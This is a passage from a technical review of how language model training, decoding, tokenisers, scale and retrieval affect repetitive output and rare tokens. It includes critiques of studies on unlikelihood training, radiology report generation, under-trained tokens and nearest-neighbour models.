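Human text contains few loops, so training on it provides few examples of the mistake that the penalty should prevent. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a second stage, which trains the model on its own output. The model takes 50 tokens of human text as input and generates the next 100 by greedy search. Each token that belongs to a sequence of words already used in the continuation receives a loss of $-\ln(1-p)$. This stage lasts only 1,500 updates, about half of which use the model's original loss so that it keeps predicting human text well.

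They tested both stages on a 16-layer transformer trained on WikiText-103, with whole words as tokens. The next table gives the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that repeat earlier ones, and the number of distinct words in all the continuations. The last column counts the distinct words the model ranks first when its context is always human text.

| Training | Perplexity | Repeated sequences: greedy | Beam | Distinct words written: greedy | Beam | Distinct words predicted |
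|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.6 | 44.2% | 52.3% | 10,800 | 9,500 | 11,800 |
| Token level | 26.9 | 28.3% | 33.6% | 13,200 | 11,700 | 12,700 |
| Sequence level | 25.4 | 13.7% | 1.9% | 13,100 | 18,300 | 12,800 |
| Both | 26.7 | 5.8% | 1.3% | 15,400 | 19,100 | 13,800 |
| Human text | – | 0.6% | 0.6% | 19,800 | 19,800 | 19,800 |

With beam search, training at both levels doubled the number of distinct words the model wrote, bringing it close to the human number. When the model predicted each next word of human text, the number of distinct words it predicted rose only from 11,800 to 13,800, a quarter of the way to the human number. A model reading human text cannot fall into a loop of its own making, so this count leaves out the benefit of breaking loops. Most of the new variety in the written text probably comes from breaking loops, which frees positions for other words. The same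 sequence-level training also cut repetition in a pretrained GPT-2 model from 50.6% to 4.2%.

Crowdworkers preferred the model trained at both levels to the ordinary model in 82% of comparisons when both used beam search. When the ordinary model used nucleus sampling instead, they preferred the model trained at both levels in 59%, which could be due to chance. A smaller group of language researchers made the same comparison and preferred it in 83%. The model trained with only the token-level loss won 57% of comparisons against the ordinary model, which could also be due to chance.

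Welleck and colleagues concluded that the cross-entropy objective itself is at fault. Part of their evidence is that the ordinary model's top prediction had appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word. This comparison has the same weakness as counts of distinct predictions. A repeated word is often the most likely next word, so even a perfect model's top predictions would repeat more than human text does.

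The token-level loss hardly helps with rare tokens. In the test by Yu and colleagues, the model predicted 883 more distinct tokens with this loss, of which 420 were frequent, 457 medium and only 6 rare. The number of distinct rare tokens rose from 91 to 97, compared with 300 in human text.

### Contrasting repeated tokens with the correct one

In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) criticised the gradient of the token-level unlikelihood loss for raising the logits of irrelevant tokens, such as "rescue", and for not reliably lowering those of repeated tokens. Lowering the logit of one unwanted token can raise that of another. With $\alpha = 1$ and cross-entropy included, a repeated token's logit rises if another repeated token has a probability above two thirds. Shaojie Jiang had earlier worked on FACE, the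 loss that lowers the weight of common tokens.

Their alternative compares the unwanted tokens only with the correct one:

$$L_{\text{CT}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{u \in U} e^{z_u - z_c}\Big).$$

If $U$ contained every wrong token in the vocabulary, this would be the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Jiang and colleagues restrict $U$ to the previous 60 tokens, count each token once per occurrence, and add the result to the cross-entropy. In the air-defence example, the new term adds 0.67 to the slope for "defence", subtracts 0.67 from that for "transport", and does not change that for "rescue".

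They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on WikiText-103 with each loss and generated text by greedy search.

| Training | Perplexity | Perplexity on 50-token texts | Repeated four-token sequences | Distinct tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.0 | 26.0 | 50.9% | 12,787 |
| Unlikelihood, token level | 18.9 | 26.6 | 33.9% | 14,071 |
| Unlikelihood, both levels | 18.9 | 27.4 | 14.4% | 14,378 |
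| Contrastive | 18.7 | 64.0 | 0.8% | 22,832 |
| Human text | – | – | 1.1% | 19,034 |

The contrastive loss almost eliminated repeated sequences. The model's output also contained more distinct tokens than the human text, but this is an artefact of sample length. Distinct tokens made up 2.05% of the model's output and 3.41% of the human text, which implies that the human sample was only about half as long. Longer texts contain more distinct tokens, so a human sample of equal length would very probably have contained more than the model's output.

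However, the method more than doubled perplexity on short texts. Jiang and colleagues attribute this increase to a mismatch in length between these texts and the training texts, but the same mismatch harmed the models trained with unlikelihood far less.

In a human evaluation, the contrastive model's text won 48% of comparisons with unlikelihood training at both levels and lost 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. The evaluation excluded highly repetitive texts, on which the contrastive model would have had its clearest advantage. The model's text won 27% of comparisons with human text and lost 67%.

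### Repetition in the training data

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue that models trained on human text learn to repeat themselves from the ordinary repetitions in that text. They sorted each of five text collections by the share of repeated word pairs, divided it into six parts of equal size, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

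They then reduced the model's exposure to repetition without changing the loss. Their method, repetition dropout, randomly hides repeated phrases from the attention mechanism during training, so the model has to predict the next word without them. The table shows the results on WikiText-103 with greedy search. ScaleGrad, a 2021 method, resembles unlikelihood training but changes the gradients directly to favour tokens that have not yet occurred.

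| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.6% | 22.0 |
| Unlikelihood, token level | 22.9% | 21.9 |
| Dropout of random words | 22.7% | 23.5 |
| ScaleGrad | 4.4% | 24.7 |
| Repetition dropout | 2.1% | 28.3 |
| Human text | 0.3% | – |

Repetition dropout uses plain cross-entropy, so the objective alone cannot cause the loops. The dropout also raised perplexity by more than a quarter, because earlier mentions of a word help predict later ones.

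Li and colleagues argue that unlikelihood training and similar methods work because they penalise repetitions in the training data. To test this, they restricted ScaleGrad to words that are repetitions, which make up 19% of the training text. Repeated word pairs in the output fell from 47.1% with ordinary training to 17.5%, compared with 12.5% for full ScaleGrad. Restricting the method to a random 19% of words lowered the figure to 23.0%. The random version achieved 70% of the full reduction, and the version aimed at repetitions achieved 85%. Repetitions matter more than other words, but the experiment does not show that they are the whole explanation, and it did not apply the same restriction to unlikelihood training.

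The pattern also appeared in a larger model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers in which 5.5% of word pairs are repeats. The share of repeated pairs in its output fell from 47.8% to 15.1%. Fine-tuning instead on instructions made from Wikipedia text, with 10.3% repeats, raised the share to 54.1%. The two datasets differ in many ways besides repetition, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments with a single text collection.

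Li and colleagues classified 300 repeated word pairs from WikiText-103 by the purpose of the repetition. Almost half served grammar, about a quarter related to the article's topic, and the rest were stock phrases such as "pair of". Hiding the earlier occurrence noticeably lowered the model's probability for topic words but hardly affected the other two kinds. Topic words include names and technical terms, many of them rare, so copying from the context is probably one of the main ways a model gets rare words right. A penalty on all earlier words discourages this copying.

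### Rare terms in radiology reports

A radiologist's report on a chest X-ray consists largely of stock phrases, and its most important word may be rare in the text generation system's training data. Wu and colleagues divided the vocabularies of two collections of reports into fifths by frequency. The most frequent fifth made up more than 82% of the text. The most common disease-related terms included "pleural", "effusion" and "lung", while the infrequent ones included "diverticula", "hemorrhage" and "shrapnel".

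They also report that more than 80% of medical terms are infrequent, but they define "infrequent" as the least frequent four fifths of the vocabulary. If medical terms were spread randomly across the vocabulary, about 80% of them would be infrequent too. The figure confirms that most medical terms are rare, as most words are, but it is weak evidence that they are rarer than other words.

The smaller collection, IU X-Ray from Indiana University, has 3,955 reports averaging 36 tokens each. The larger, MIMIC-CXR, has 227,835 reports from a Boston hospital, averaging 60 tokens. Following earlier studies, Wu and colleagues deleted every word that occurred fewer than three times in the IU X-Ray training reports, which left 789 distinct words. None of the systems could produce the deleted words, so the experiments leave out the rarest words.

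They compared four earlier report generators from 2018 to 2022: a recurrent network, two transformers with an added memory, and a version of one of those transformers trained by reinforcement learning. For each system, they computed an F1 score (the F-measure used earlier for translation) by comparing the tokens in its reports with those in the radiologists' reports. They called the top eighth, sixth or quarter of the vocabulary frequent and all other tokens rare. Across the three cut-offs and both collections, these systems scored between 30 and 65 out of 100 on frequent tokens and between 0 and 6 on rare ones.

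### How TIMER chooses the tokens to penalise

Wu and colleagues' own system, TIMER (short for Token Imbalance Adapter), adds an unlikelihood loss to the cross-entropy. Its penalised set does not depend on what the report has already mentioned. For each report, the system computes the average probability $\bar p_u$ that the generator gives to token $u$ over all positions, and adds

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{u \in U} \ln(1 - \bar p_u).$$

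A second, small network chooses the set $U$, which is meant to contain the frequent tokens that the generator currently overuses. For each token in the vocabulary, this policy network receives one number, the token's predicted share of the report multiplied by its actual share. It then computes a probability for each token and uses these probabilities to sample the set, so every report has its own set.

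Training alternates between two loops:

1. In the inner loop, the generator learns from a batch of reports, with the cross-entropy and the penalty on the chosen tokens.
2. In the outer loop, the system compares the generator before and after that update and turns the difference into a reward. The policy network becomes more likely to choose sets that earn a high reward.

The reward should rise when the reports improve and when the F1 scores of frequent, medium and rare tokens move closer together. Another network predicts the reward, and the policy network learns from the difference between the actual and predicted reward, which steadies its training. The outer loop runs after every inner update on IU X-Ray and after every hundred inner updates on MIMIC-CXR.

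### TIMER's results

The table compares TIMER with the best of the four earlier systems in each column. (The best system is not the same one throughout.)

| Collection | Frequent tokens | Rare: best earlier | Rare: TIMER | Frequent: best earlier | Frequent: TIMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU X-Ray | top eighth | 5.9 | 13.2 | 62.7 | 61.9 |
| IU X-Ray | top sixth | 5.8 | 5.9 | 65.1 | 67.8 |
| IU X-Ray | top quarter | 2.6 | 8.7 | 63.9 | 64.0 |
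| MIMIC-CXR | top eighth | 2.5 | 3.2 | 52.0 | 52.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR | top sixth | 2.0 | 2.0 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR | top quarter | 0.3 | 0.6 | 51.1 | 51.4 |

TIMER had the highest score on rare tokens in all six comparisons, but its lead was 0.2 points or less in two of them. On MIMIC-CXR, by far the larger collection, its rare-token score never exceeded 3.2 out of 100. Even a doubling from 0.3 to 0.6 would make almost no difference to a patient.

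TIMER's result on IU X-Ray is also odd. Its score on rare tokens rose from 5.9 to 8.7 when the cut-off between frequent and rare tokens moved from the top sixth to the top quarter. That move takes the most common tokens out of the rare group, which should make the group harder, and the earlier systems' scores did fall. With small counts of rare tokens, a few lucky matches could cause such a rise.

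TIMER's most striking gain was in clinical accuracy. An automatic labeller extracted the findings from each generated report, and the F1 score for these findings was 94.4 on IU X-Ray and 75.9 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 65.1 and 49.5 for the best earlier systems. To find out which part of the method was responsible, Wu and colleagues also trained one version of the generator without a penalty and another with a penalty on a fixed set of the most frequent tokens (100 for IU X-Ray and 600 for MIMIC-CXR).

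| Collection and measure | No penalty | Fixed set | TIMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| IU X-Ray, BLEU-1 (single words) | 47.9 | 44.7 | 49.3 |
| IU X-Ray, BLEU-4 (up to four words) | 16.0 | 16.4 | 18.6 |
| IU X-Ray, clinical F1 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 94.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR, BLEU-1 | 35.3 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR, BLEU-4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR, clinical F1 | 70.3 | 68.9 | 75.9 |

Penalising a fixed set of frequent tokens gave lower scores than no penalty on six of the seven measures for IU X-Ray and on four of the seven for MIMIC-CXR. Wu and colleagues nevertheless write that the unlikelihood loss and the policy network both improve performance on all measures.

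Even without the penalty, the generator beat every earlier system on clinical accuracy by more than 20 points. About four fifths of TIMER's clinical advantage is therefore unrelated to unlikelihood training or token frequency. The comparison also includes no separate scores for rare tokens, so the penalty's effect on them is unknown.

### Errors in the printed formulas

Two of the paper's formulas cannot be right as printed. The first defines the average probability as

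$$\bar p_u = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \ln p(u \mid y_1, \dots, y_l),$$

where $L$ is the length of the report. This is an average of logarithms, which is negative, although the text calls it an average probability. The penalty would still fall as the token became less likely, but it would have no lowest value and would keep pushing hard on tokens that were already improbable. For a token with a probability of 0.001 at every position, the push would be over a hundred times as strong as with an ordinary average.

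With an ordinary average, however, the penalty would be very mild. The cross-entropy adds up a loss for each of the report's tokens, while the penalty counts each chosen token once per report. For a model that ignored the context, penalising one token in reports of 36 tokens would lower that token's optimal probability by only one part in 37. A change that small could hardly explain the three-point drop in BLEU with the fixed set on IU X-Ray. Either the software weighted the two losses differently, or much of the drop was chance.

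The printed reward has the wrong sign. Its part for token balance is the average gap between the F1 scores of the frequent, medium and rare groups, $F_h$, $F_m$ and $F_l$:

$$R_m = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(|F_h - F_l| + |F_m - F_l| + |F_h - F_m|\right),$$

and the reward is the increase in $R_m$ plus the increase in the generation loss. Suppose the three scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, so that $R_m$ is 0.4. If an update raised the rare score to 0.1, $R_m$ would fall to 0.33, and the policy network would lose reward for an improvement. It would also gain reward when the generation loss went up. One minus sign in front of the whole reward would correct both parts, so this may be a slip in the writing and not in the experiment. The accompanying text adds to the confusion by describing $R_m$ as an average of the three F1 scores. Wu and colleagues released their code, so other researchers can check which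 version produced the results.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no radiologist judged the reports. The three samples they print do not support the claim about rare terms. They point to "pleural effusion" as a medical term that TIMER supplied, but "pleural" and "effusion" are both on their list of the most frequent terms. In one case, the radiologist had described a calcification in the left upper lobe, probably a granuloma, but TIMER's report omitted it and listed only normal findings. The samples from the earlier system are strings of unconnected words, such as "levocurvature level sequelae". They are unlikely to be typical, because the system could not have reached its BLEU-4 score of 16.5 if it usually wrote like that.

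### Rare findings in the reports of 2025 and 2026

Later studies mostly score findings instead of tokens, and the two can differ in frequency. A normal report often states that there is no pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), so the word can be common where the condition is rare. A system may then produce the word easily but still miss the condition when it is present.

Newer generators still do worse on rare findings. *Reason Like a Radiologist* (2025) introduced BoxMed-RL, which trains a model to reason step by step and rewards it for reports that match the image. The model's F1 score for each finding on MIMIC-CXR rose with the logarithm of the finding's frequency (a rank correlation of 0.67), and the model was weak on fractures and lung lesions.

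In *Ran Score*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared seven generators on 3,000 reports from the same collection, using 21 types of finding. The best system had an F1 score of 0.50 when each occurrence of a finding counted equally and 0.33 when each type of finding counted equally. The second average, which gives rare findings much more weight, was lower for all seven systems. Senior radiologists read 50 reports from each system and judged many of them clinically unreliable. Their ranking of the systems broadly agreed with the scores.

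The gap is wider for CT scans, where a system must describe a whole volume and has less training data. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four generators on chest CT scans with 18 possible findings. The systems detected 0% to 9% of cases for the rarest quarter of findings and 19% to 30% for the most common quarter. One system, CT-CHAT, gave the same normal report to 29% of patients, while the most repeated human-written report covered less than 1%. *ReportQA* (2026) describes a similar tendency, a strong negative bias in which models lean towards reporting that a finding is absent.

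These CT systems lose much of the information about the patient when they write the report. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues took three image encoders, the networks that turn a scan into vectors, and trained a simple classifier on each. The classifier's F1 score rose from 0.39 with the weakest encoder to 0.51 with the strongest. A language model trained to write reports from the same vectors stayed between 0.18 and 0.19, so the extra information that the stronger encoders captured did not reach the reports.

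In their remedy, CLarGen, a classifier first decides which findings are present, and a medical language model then writes the report from that list, using similar past reports as a guide. CLarGen detected 63% of cases for the rare findings and 62% for the common ones. The classifier's loss gives rare findings more weight, which encourages it to report them. Some of the gain came with more false alarms, since on average 41% of the findings CLarGen reported were correct, compared with 49% for CT-CHAT. Its BLEU score was also lower than those of all four earlier systems, which is another reason to distrust BLEU as a measure of rare terms. *CARE-X* (2026) likewise adds a separate classifier to a report generator and tests it on five acute conditions, each present in 3% to 5% of the X-rays.

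Small findings can be hard to detect, as can rare ones, and fractures and lung lesions are both small and rare. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) set nine image classifiers to catch 95% of cases and measured how many healthy images they then cleared correctly. The average was 34% for diffuse findings and only 15% for small, localised ones. Rare findings were also difficult for most of the models. In ChestX-ray14, another large collection, *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) found that infiltration, the most frequent finding with 12,375 training images, was also the hardest, while several rare findings were visually distinctive. A generator that misses small fractures may therefore need better image recognition more than a different token loss.

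## What tokenisers, larger models and retrieval change

The remedies described so far change the embeddings or the loss. Developers can also choose a different vocabulary, train a larger model, have the model retrieve stored text during generation, or change the training data. Some of these choices make rare words harder to predict.

### Rare words and rare tokens

A tokeniser can avoid a rare token by splitting a rare word into pieces, but the model must still choose the right pieces in the right order. In the vocabulary of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025, "pseudocode" consists of the tokens "pseud" and "ocode", as Finke notes. The word's probability is the product

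$$p(\text{pseudocode}) = p(\text{pseud} \mid \text{context}) \times p(\text{ocode} \mid \text{context, pseud}).$$

Suppose "pseudocode" occurs twice in a million words, and other words that begin with "pseud", such as "pseudonym", occur eight times. The table uses invented probabilities for a passage about algorithms.

| Unit | Occurrences per million words | Probability | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
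| "pseud" | 10 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 50 |
| "ocode" | 2 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Whole word | 2 | 0.018 | 4.02 | 56 |

In this example, the rare word is hard to predict even though the rare token is easy. Nearly all the difficulty falls on "pseud", which is five times as common as the word. A study that sorts losses by token frequency would therefore miss the problem, but one that adds up the losses of each word's pieces would detect it. Splitting words also does not remove the bias of decoding methods. Greedy search writes "pseudocode" only if "pseud" is the most probable token, and a token with a probability of 0.02 almost never is.

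Splitting helps the model learn, because the embedding of "pseud" gets five times as many examples as a token for the whole word would. But the text still contains only two examples of how people use "pseudocode".

No practical vocabulary could include every word as a single token. *Tokenization with Split Trees* (2026) counted 58 million distinct word-like units in 175 gigabytes of English web text. The 700,000 most common units made up 99% of the text, and even 700,000 is several times the size of today's largest vocabularies.

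### Where a larger vocabulary lowers the loss

A larger vocabulary keeps more words whole, but most of the tokens it adds are rare. In the film reviews that Pinto and colleagues studied, the share of the vocabulary below their 95% frequency cut-off grew with vocabulary size and levelled off at about 85%. Rarer tokens also appear in fewer training batches, which can worsen the optimiser's bias against them when batches are small.

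Kim measured the effect by changing the vocabulary size while keeping the training text the same. With a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens, nearly all of the 2,500 most common words were already single tokens, so larger vocabularies mainly added rarer ones. The table shows the loss per word on unseen educational web text for vocabularies of 24,000 and 196,000 tokens. The model sizes exclude the embeddings.

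| Model and training sample | 2,500 most common words | 20,000 rarest words | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | about 0.1 lower | 11.18 → 13.40 | 3.18 → 3.14 |
| 85 million parameters, 30 billion tokens | 3.85 → 3.74 | 10.20 → 11.79 | 2.99 → 2.94 |
| 450 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | 3.77 → 3.68 | 9.69 → 12.76 | 2.99 → 2.89 |

(The figures for common words exceed the overall loss, presumably because they give every word equal weight however often it occurs.)

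The larger vocabulary lowered the overall loss by improving predictions of common words. For the rarest words, the typical probability fell to about a ninth, a fifth and a twenty-first of its value with the small vocabulary in the three settings. Kim attributes this to sparse data, since a rare word made of pieces shared with other words in the small vocabulary is more likely to be a single token with few examples in the large one. More training text reduced the penalty, but a larger network did not. The 450-million-parameter model beat the smaller one on rare words by 1.5 with the small vocabulary and by 0.6 with the large one.

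Comparing models with different vocabularies requires care, even when the loss is measured per word or per byte instead of per token. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) considered untrained models that give every token the same probability, so that a model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has a loss of $\ln V$ on each token. Enlarging the vocabulary raises the loss per token but reduces the number of tokens, and the two effects do not cancel. Although none of the models had learned anything, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens gave the lowest loss per byte on English web text.

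Kim's results hold despite this objection. The smallest vocabulary in the study has the head start on English text, so the head start cannot explain why the largest vocabulary had the lowest overall loss. On rare words, the large vocabulary has the head start. An untrained model has a loss of 12.2 on a word that is a single token in a vocabulary of 196,000, and 30.3 on a word split into three tokens from a vocabulary of 24,000. The trained models nevertheless did better on rare words with the small vocabulary.

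A lower average loss may also matter less than it seems. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined models with the same architecture and training documents but 85 different tokenisers. On four benchmarks, the correlation between loss per byte and test scores ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, whereas a strong link would give a value near −1.

Some newer tokenisers use the extra vocabulary for common phrases instead of rare fragments. SuperBPE begins with ordinary byte-pair encoding, then allows merges across spaces, so a frequent phrase such as "of the" can become one token. Kim reports that this gives a less skewed distribution of token frequencies than ordinary byte-pair encoding with the same number of tokens. In their own tests, SuperBPE's developers found that the average benchmark score rose from 39.8 to as much as 43.8 with a vocabulary of 200,000, but they did not break that gain down by word frequency.

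### Under-trained tokens

Some tokens in a vocabulary hardly ever occur in the model's training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls these tokens under-trained. They are also known as glitch tokens because a prompt that contains one can produce garbled or irrelevant output.

Byte-pair encoding creates many rare tokens because it builds long tokens from shorter ones and keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome", a fragment of the username "TheNitromeFan". Once the longer token exists, the fragment almost never occurs alone. *MinGram* (2026) found similar fragments in a byte-pair vocabulary, including "Entreprene" and "lawsu", which occurred 16 and 17 times in a large training corpus. That vocabulary had 172 tokens with a frequency below one in ten million. A vocabulary from the Unigram method, which starts with a long list of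 candidates and prunes it, had 24.

Tokens can also be under-trained because the tokeniser and the model were trained on different text. A username that appears often on a web forum can get its own token but barely appear in the model's training text. For the code model StarCoder2, Land and Bartolo traced several under-trained tokens to single documents, including a list of solutions to a word game.

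Output embeddings reveal these tokens because the gradient pushes described earlier move them all in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take a set $R$ of tokens known to be unused, average their output embeddings, and measure every other token's cosine distance from that average:

$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R} w_j, \qquad d_i = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot u}{\lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert u \rVert}.$$

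A small $d_i$ suggests that a token is under-trained. For models without weight tying, the length of the input embedding is usually used instead, because weight decay shrinks it towards zero if the token hardly ever occurs.

They then test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with prompts that should make the model repeat the token, and confirm a token if its probability never reaches 1%. On OLMo v1.7, whose training text is public, the embedding measures closely tracked how often tokens occurred, across the whole frequency range. When they tested every token in that model's vocabulary, they confirmed 191, including 175 that the 2% search had found.

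| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 |

Pythia and OLMo use essentially the same tokeniser, which was built from Pythia's training text. OLMo was trained on different text and has more than ten times as many under-trained tokens as Pythia. Likewise, GPT-J uses GPT-2 XL's tokeniser and has three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL. A mismatch between the tokeniser's training text and the model's therefore matters a great deal, separately from vocabulary size.

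The counts are minimums. In Qwen1.5, 83% of the tested tokens failed, so many more probably lie beyond the 2% limit. The test also leaves out both character fragments and tokens that the tokeniser can never produce. These omissions may explain why *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found 214 vocabulary entries that never occur in Pythia's 300 billion training tokens, while Land and Bartolo confirmed only 14.

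Newer models still mishandle many tokens, though not always for lack of training. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten open-weight models could repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. In repetition, the task closest to Land and Bartolo's test, Qwen3.8-27B failed on 6.8% of its tokens, GLM-4.7-Flash on 7.9% and Gemma-4-31B on 8.3%. This test is much broader than Land and Bartolo's, and Llama 3.1 8B failed to repeat 11,733 tokens, about 20 times as many as they confirmed for Llama 3 8B. The failures include character fragments and cases in which the model has learned the token but does not copy it exactly, so they do not show whether under-training has become more or less common.

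Evidence about closed models is more indirect. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o could not repeat many under-trained tokens, and that GPT-4o had new ones, some of which apparently came from Chinese advertisements. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke used the lengths of gpt-oss's embeddings as clues to OpenAI's training text. One reader objected that several other factors also affect an embedding's length.

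Tang and colleagues replace faulty tokens with sequences of reliable tokens that spell the same text, leaving the model's weights unchanged. For each faulty token, they search for such a sequence and keep it if the model then passes a series of checks. This repaired 85% of the faulty tokens on average, and the loss per byte on passages that contained such tokens fell by 8.4%.

However, splitting cannot be a blanket rule. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules behind all of Qwen3.8-27B's faulty tokens, they repaired 41% of those tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones, and the total number of failures rose. For instance, the faulty token "rastructure" is a step in building "Infrastructure", which works well as a single token.

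Multi-word tokens may prevent some of these leftovers. *MUTANT* (2025) trained two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Their vocabularies shared the first 90%, and the last 10% was multi-word tokens in one and more subwords in the other. The version with multi-word tokens had far fewer tokens whose embeddings resembled those of unused tokens.

### Larger models

A larger network makes rare words easier to predict, unlike a larger vocabulary. Oh and colleagues found this effect of network size in eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

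Kim looks at three of the same models but concludes that increasing model size, like increasing vocabulary size, mainly improves predictions of the 2,500 most common words. The published figures do not fully support this. Multiplying the overall loss by the common words' share of it gives this approximate split.

| Pythia model | Overall loss | From the 2,500 most common words | From all other words |
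|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 4.32 | 2.07 | 2.25 |
| 1 billion | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| 6.9 billion | 2.26 | 1.58 | 0.68 |

Words outside the top 2,500 accounted for about 80% of the improvement between the two smaller models and about 30% between the two larger ones. The smallest model did unusually badly on this test text, which may exaggerate the first improvement, and many words outside the top 2,500 are only moderately rare. Still, the figures fit Oh and colleagues' finding better than the claim that rare words lag behind as models get larger.

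*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested small models after heavy quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. The models could still use a rare word from the prompt in a sentence, even when they could no longer define it. Models with more parameters kept more of their definitions (a rank correlation of 0.72). Vocabulary size made almost no difference (0.12), which is evidence against the idea that keeping rare words as single tokens helps models retain their definitions.

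### Rare words in grammar tests and reworded problems

Large models handle the grammar of rare words well. For *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*, White and Arase (2026) built FreqBLiMP from the BLiMP sentence pairs by replacing the content words but keeping the grammatical contrast. The pair "Irene hired that man" and "Irene hired those man" becomes "Irene revitalized that procurator" and "Irene revitalized those procurator".

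They drew the replacements from three frequency bands and measured the accuracy of four models released in 2024.

| Replacement words | Occurrences per million words | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BLiMP) | – | 80.4% | 79.6% | 79.7% | 81.8% |
| Common | 4 to 100 | 73.8% | 72.7% | 72.5% | 75.3% |
| Rare | 0.16 to 1 | 72.8% | 71.5% | 71.7% | 75.6% |
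| Very rare | 0.016 to 0.1 | 71.9% | 70.5% | 70.8% | 74.9% |

Replacing the words with common ones lowered scores by about 7 percentage points, probably because the sentences no longer made much sense. Using very rare words instead lowered scores by only another 0.4 to 2.2 points. The larger Llama models did no better than the smallest one.

LongTail-Swap, the earlier test that swaps two words between sentences, showed much larger drops, even on grammatical agreement. This is partly because both sentences of a FreqBLiMP pair usually contain the same rare words, so a model can often pass without having learned them. "Rare" also means something different in the two tests. LongTail-Swap includes words that occur once in the model's training text, while a word from FreqBLiMP's rarest band would occur 16,000 to 100,000 times in a trillion words of training text.

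Rare wording can also make a question harder for a model to answer. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite primary-school maths problems in common and in uncommon words. For each problem, they kept the versions with the highest and lowest average word frequency. They discarded the problem unless three human annotators agreed that the meaning had not changed, which left about 740 pairs.

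| Model | Correct, uncommon wording | Correct, common wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 88.8% |

Common wording raised each model's score by about 8 points. Word frequency may not explain the whole gain, because the instructions asked for "more complex" words in one version and "simpler" ones in the other. The scores are also low for models that usually solve around 90% of such problems, so the rewriting or the scoring may have introduced errors. The experiment also tests how well models read rare words, not how often they write them.

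All the models in the last two tables date from 2024, so the results do not show how large the gap is in the strongest models of late 2026. The FreqBLiMP method also needs the probability of a whole sentence, which companies often do not release for closed models.

### Nearest-neighbour language models

If a model has seen too few examples of a rare token to learn it, it might look the examples up instead. A nearest-neighbour language model does this with a datastore, a large table made from ordinary text. For every position in that text, the table stores the vector that the model computes from the context, together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, the system does the following:

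1. It computes the vector for the current context and finds the $k$ stored vectors closest to it.
2. It gives each of these neighbours a weight of $e^{-d/\tau}$, where $d$ is its distance and $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
3. It adds up the weights for each next token and rescales them to sum to one, which gives the probabilities $p_{\text{kNN}}$.
4. It mixes these with the model's own probabilities:

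$$p = \lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}} + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}.$$

In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) tested whether rare tokens benefit most from retrieval, as researchers had expected. They used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and a datastore of 117 million tokens from Wikipedia. They chose test articles with many rare word sequences and set $\lambda$ to 0.25. The datastore lowered overall perplexity from 17.3 to 15.7. But when the correct token occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore, the neighbours gave it a lower average probability than GPT-2 XL did alone, and the gap was largest below 1,000 occurrences. The table shows four of their examples, with the mixture probability calculated from the formula.

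| Token | Occurrences in the datastore | GPT-2 XL alone | Neighbours alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.518 | 0.137 | 0.423 |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 0.247 |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.309 | 0.016 | 0.236 |
| song | 67,141 | 0.421 | 0.525 | 0.447 |

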